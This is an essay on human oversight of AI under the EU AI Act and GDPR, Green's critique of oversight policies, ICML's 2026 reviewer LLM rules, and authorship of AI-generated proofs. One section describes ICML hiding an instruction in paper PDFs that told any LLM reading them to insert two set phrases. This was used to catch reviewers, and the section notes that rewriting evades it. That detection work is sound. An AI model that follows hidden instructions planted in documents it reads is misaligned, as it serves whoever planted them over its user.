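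The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its technical standards. A provider that follows a published standard will be presumed to comply with the law, so the standards may matter more in practice than the general wording of Article 14. If a standard requires only a visible stop button, many providers will build only that. If it requires tests of whether people notice errors, providers will have to run them or show in some other way that their systems comply.

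*AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), an opinion piece on the Act, argues that nobody explains how to provide this oversight or enforce it. The point about providing oversight is largely fair. The Act does, however, set fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of the deployer's duties. Each country decides how far public bodies can be fined, so a city might face no fine.

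### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

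An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every automated decision, according to the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making. Those decisions would still count as "solely" automated. The European Data Protection Board, the authorities' present joint body, has endorsed the guidelines. They require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result doesn't meet this standard.

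Suppose the agents propose closing a tenant's heating complaint. Leaving someone without heating in winter plausibly affects them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, though this is open to argument. An officer who sees only "contractor visited" may have the authority and expertise to refuse, but hasn't considered the tenant's message that the radiators are cold. The city could therefore have trouble showing that the officer's approval was meaningful.

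The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in 2023, after drivers had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that the staff's part was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

Also in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the person's role came after the automated step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the bank's decision. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. It noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

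This makes agreement rates legally relevant even though they are poor evidence of attention. If an officer follows 99% of the agents' recommendations, the city would need other evidence that the officer has real influence, such as successful test requests or notes showing what the officer looked at.

Article 22 protects individuals against particular decisions about them. It doesn't help tenants harmed by a badly chosen theme in the housing report, because the report isn't a decision about any one of them.

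### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green objects that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often fail to tell the two apart. Green also argues that if the person can't correct the algorithm, a rule that requires a person gives the public a false sense of security and makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can respond to complaints about the algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

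Replacing "solely automated" with "meaningful" oversight doesn't resolve this, because the stricter wording raises the standard for the person without making anyone better at the task.

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For housing benefit, the city would test its officers on cases with known errors and publish the results before the council voted. If the officers caught only 5 of 50 wrong refusals, the city could no longer present them as the safeguard.

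This approach has drawbacks. A trial run may overstate how well officers will do after six months of routine, and councillors may approve a bad system because it saves money. A demanding test could also keep in place an existing procedure in which officials working alone make just as many mistakes, so the city should run the same cases through its current procedure and let the council compare the two error rates. These difficulties don't justify the usual practice of naming an overseer without ever testing whether that person can do the job.

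The AI Act addresses part of Green's criticism. It mentions automation bias, requires overseers to have competence and authority, and makes the provider and deployer responsible for the conditions of oversight. Article 27 also comes close to Green's first stage by requiring public bodies to assess how most Annex III systems affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe the human oversight, and the body must notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

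But the city could accurately describe its oversight without any evidence that the oversight works, and notifying an authority doesn't mean getting its approval. The Act doesn't require a public vote either. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, since the experts in the EduPanel study knew the system could be wrong and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

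The Act requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which a court or standards body might interpret as a demand for test results. That would answer most of Green's first objection. It would not meet his demand for democratic approval, because the Act treats oversight mainly as a matter of product safety. The city can go further than the Act requires by submitting its officers' results to the council.

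### Who counts as an author

The rules of academic publishing start from a person who made the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes some of the most widely used. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires every author to meet all four of these criteria:

1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
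2. They drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and to see that any question about its accuracy or integrity is investigated and resolved.

Someone who meets only some of these criteria belongs in the acknowledgements. Proofreading, raising money and general supervision of a research group are not enough by themselves for authorship. ICMJE adds that anyone who meets the first criterion should have the chance to meet the others, so a senior researcher can't keep a junior one off the paper by never showing them the draft.

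In the housing case, the researcher who chose the themes and wrote the findings would qualify as an author under the ICMJE criteria. The analyst who checked the finished report might meet the second criterion and could agree to the third and fourth, but would not meet the first. The caseworker who corrected how damp complaints were filed would probably get an acknowledgement. An ICMJE author is therefore a co-author in the sense used here who is also accountable for the work.

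A chatbot can't be an author under these rules because it can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, takes the same position and adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. COPE expects authors to disclose which tool they used and how, and holds them fully responsible for the parts the tool produced. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement, according to its page *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

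ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January with a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*. The committee asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. It also makes people responsible for citing the right sources, since a tool may reuse someone's work without credit.

ICMJE says to disclose AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and AI help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. It gives no example of an AI system that supplied the central idea.

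### Two sets of rules for reviewers

Reviewers are expected to form their own judgments of a paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to protect those judgments in 2026 with two policies. Policy A banned reviewers from using LLMs, except incidentally in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish the final review.

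ICML's Policy B did not allow reviewers to ask an LLM for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, a summary, an outline of the review or questions for the authors. In the conference's example of good practice, the reviewer reads the paper with an LLM available for questions, writes down the strengths, weaknesses and overall judgment without it, and then uses it only to improve the wording. The AI provides clarification and the person does the work, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement in a human-agent system.

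Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either was acceptable. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the conference found 506 of these reviewers had used LLMs anyway, in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

ICML caught them by putting an instruction in each paper's PDF, hidden from human readers, that told any LLM reading the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The conference drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the odds of any given pair were below one in ten billion. A person then checked every flagged review. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001.

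The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The papers belonged to 398 offending "reciprocal reviewers", people who review for the conference in connection with a paper of their own. The other 108 offenders were not reciprocal reviewers for any active paper. ICML also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used LLMs for more than half of their reviews. When a paper was rejected, any co-authors lost the submission too, whether or not they knew about the reviews.

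The 1% is a minimum, because the method was publicly known for nearly the whole review period and a reviewer could defeat it by rewriting the LLM's text. Agarwal and colleagues believe it may have caught only the most careless cases, in which someone gave the file to an LLM and copied the answer.

ICML also states that it is not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The reviewers had broken an agreement, which is enough to justify a penalty. But the hidden phrases couldn't show whether a reviewer understood the objections in the review, and ICML took no action under this scheme against Policy B reviewers who handed their judgment to an LLM. It enforced its rule on LLM use because it could detect that use.

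Ye thinks the episode shows the limits of detection. Policy B is stricter than Ye's standard of owning a judgment, since it forbids asking an LLM for criticism even if the reviewer then checks it and agrees. One argument for Policy B is that people who see a model's answer first tend to shift towards it and may sincerely believe that they agree. Ye's standard is closer to what authors need from a reviewer, but checking that reviewers meet it would require someone to question them, and ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews.

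The 2026 rules of ICLR, another machine learning conference, instead require authors and reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and make them responsible for its output. This policy requires more honesty from reviewers but gives them more freedom in how they work.

### Authors who mainly checked the proof

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists looked for a way to find one without random choices, in time strictly proportional to the size of the network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on 23 November, provides such a method.

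In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes three researchers on how they got their result. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers then carefully verified the result, and simplified and clarified the treatment.

ICMJE writes its authorship criteria for medical journals, and they don't bind a computer science preprint. They are still a useful test of what authorship means when the people named on a paper worked mostly as validators.

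| Criterion | What the three people did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution to the conception, design, analysis or interpretation | Simplified a result whose main ideas came from the AI | Doubtful |
| Drafting or critical review | Clarified and simplified the treatment | Yes |
| Final approval | Posted the paper under their names | Yes |
| Accountability for all aspects | Checked the result and put their names to it | Probably |

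The first criterion is the difficult one. If the three chose the problem and decided which of the model's ideas to pursue, they contributed to the conception, though "minimal" intervention suggests they contributed little. A generous reader could also count the simplification as analysis. On a strict reading they don't meet the criterion, and ICMJE would put them in the acknowledgements. The AI can't be an author either, because it can't take responsibility, so on the strict reading a major result would have no authors.

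That would be absurd, and it results from the criteria's built-in assumption that whoever contributes the substance of a paper can also answer for it. This was usually true when people had all the ideas. Here the AI contributed most of the substance, but only the people can answer for it.

COPE's position avoids the problem more easily because it focuses on responsibility and disclosure. The three named the model and its effort settings, and stated what they had contributed themselves. Readers therefore know whom to ask about a gap in the argument and aren't misled about where the ideas came from.

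The three were probably right to put their names on the paper, as long as readers take those names as a promise to defend the result, not as credit for discovering it. Journal referees often check proofs and suggest simplifications without becoming authors, but they can rely on the authors to answer for the work, and nobody but these three could answer for this paper. Simplifying a proof also takes more understanding than approving it, because the person has to know which parts can go. It is still fair to object that this makes authorship too easy to obtain, since anyone with access to a strong model could collect papers by checking its output.

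Authors can make the division clearer by listing their changes. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), on a related problem about spanning trees, Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm and a proof that a version of the problem is hard. The paper reports that its authors simplified the algorithm's decomposition of the network, replaced one of its subroutines and connected the hardness result to earlier work. They also wrote the manuscript, verified the results and took full responsibility. Someone who replaces part of an algorithm has a much stronger claim under the first criterion than someone who only confirms that the algorithm works.

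ICMJE encourages journals to publish statements of who contributed what, but acknowledges that these don't settle how much contribution makes someone an author. For AI-generated results, a journal could use the author list to show who is accountable for the work and the contribution statement to assign credit. Hiring and promotion committees would then have to read the statement, whereas many now count papers.

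Software may also take over much of the checking. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on another classic network problem, comes with files in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Once a computer has confirmed a proof, the people named on the paper have less reason to check the logic themselves, but they still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, credit earlier work the model may have drawn on, and explain why the method works.

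Khanna, Putterman and Song could take responsibility for the algorithm by checking a proof they hadn't come up with, because a proof is either correct or incorrect. The city couldn't use the same arrangement for its housing report, because no such check exists for the report's themes.
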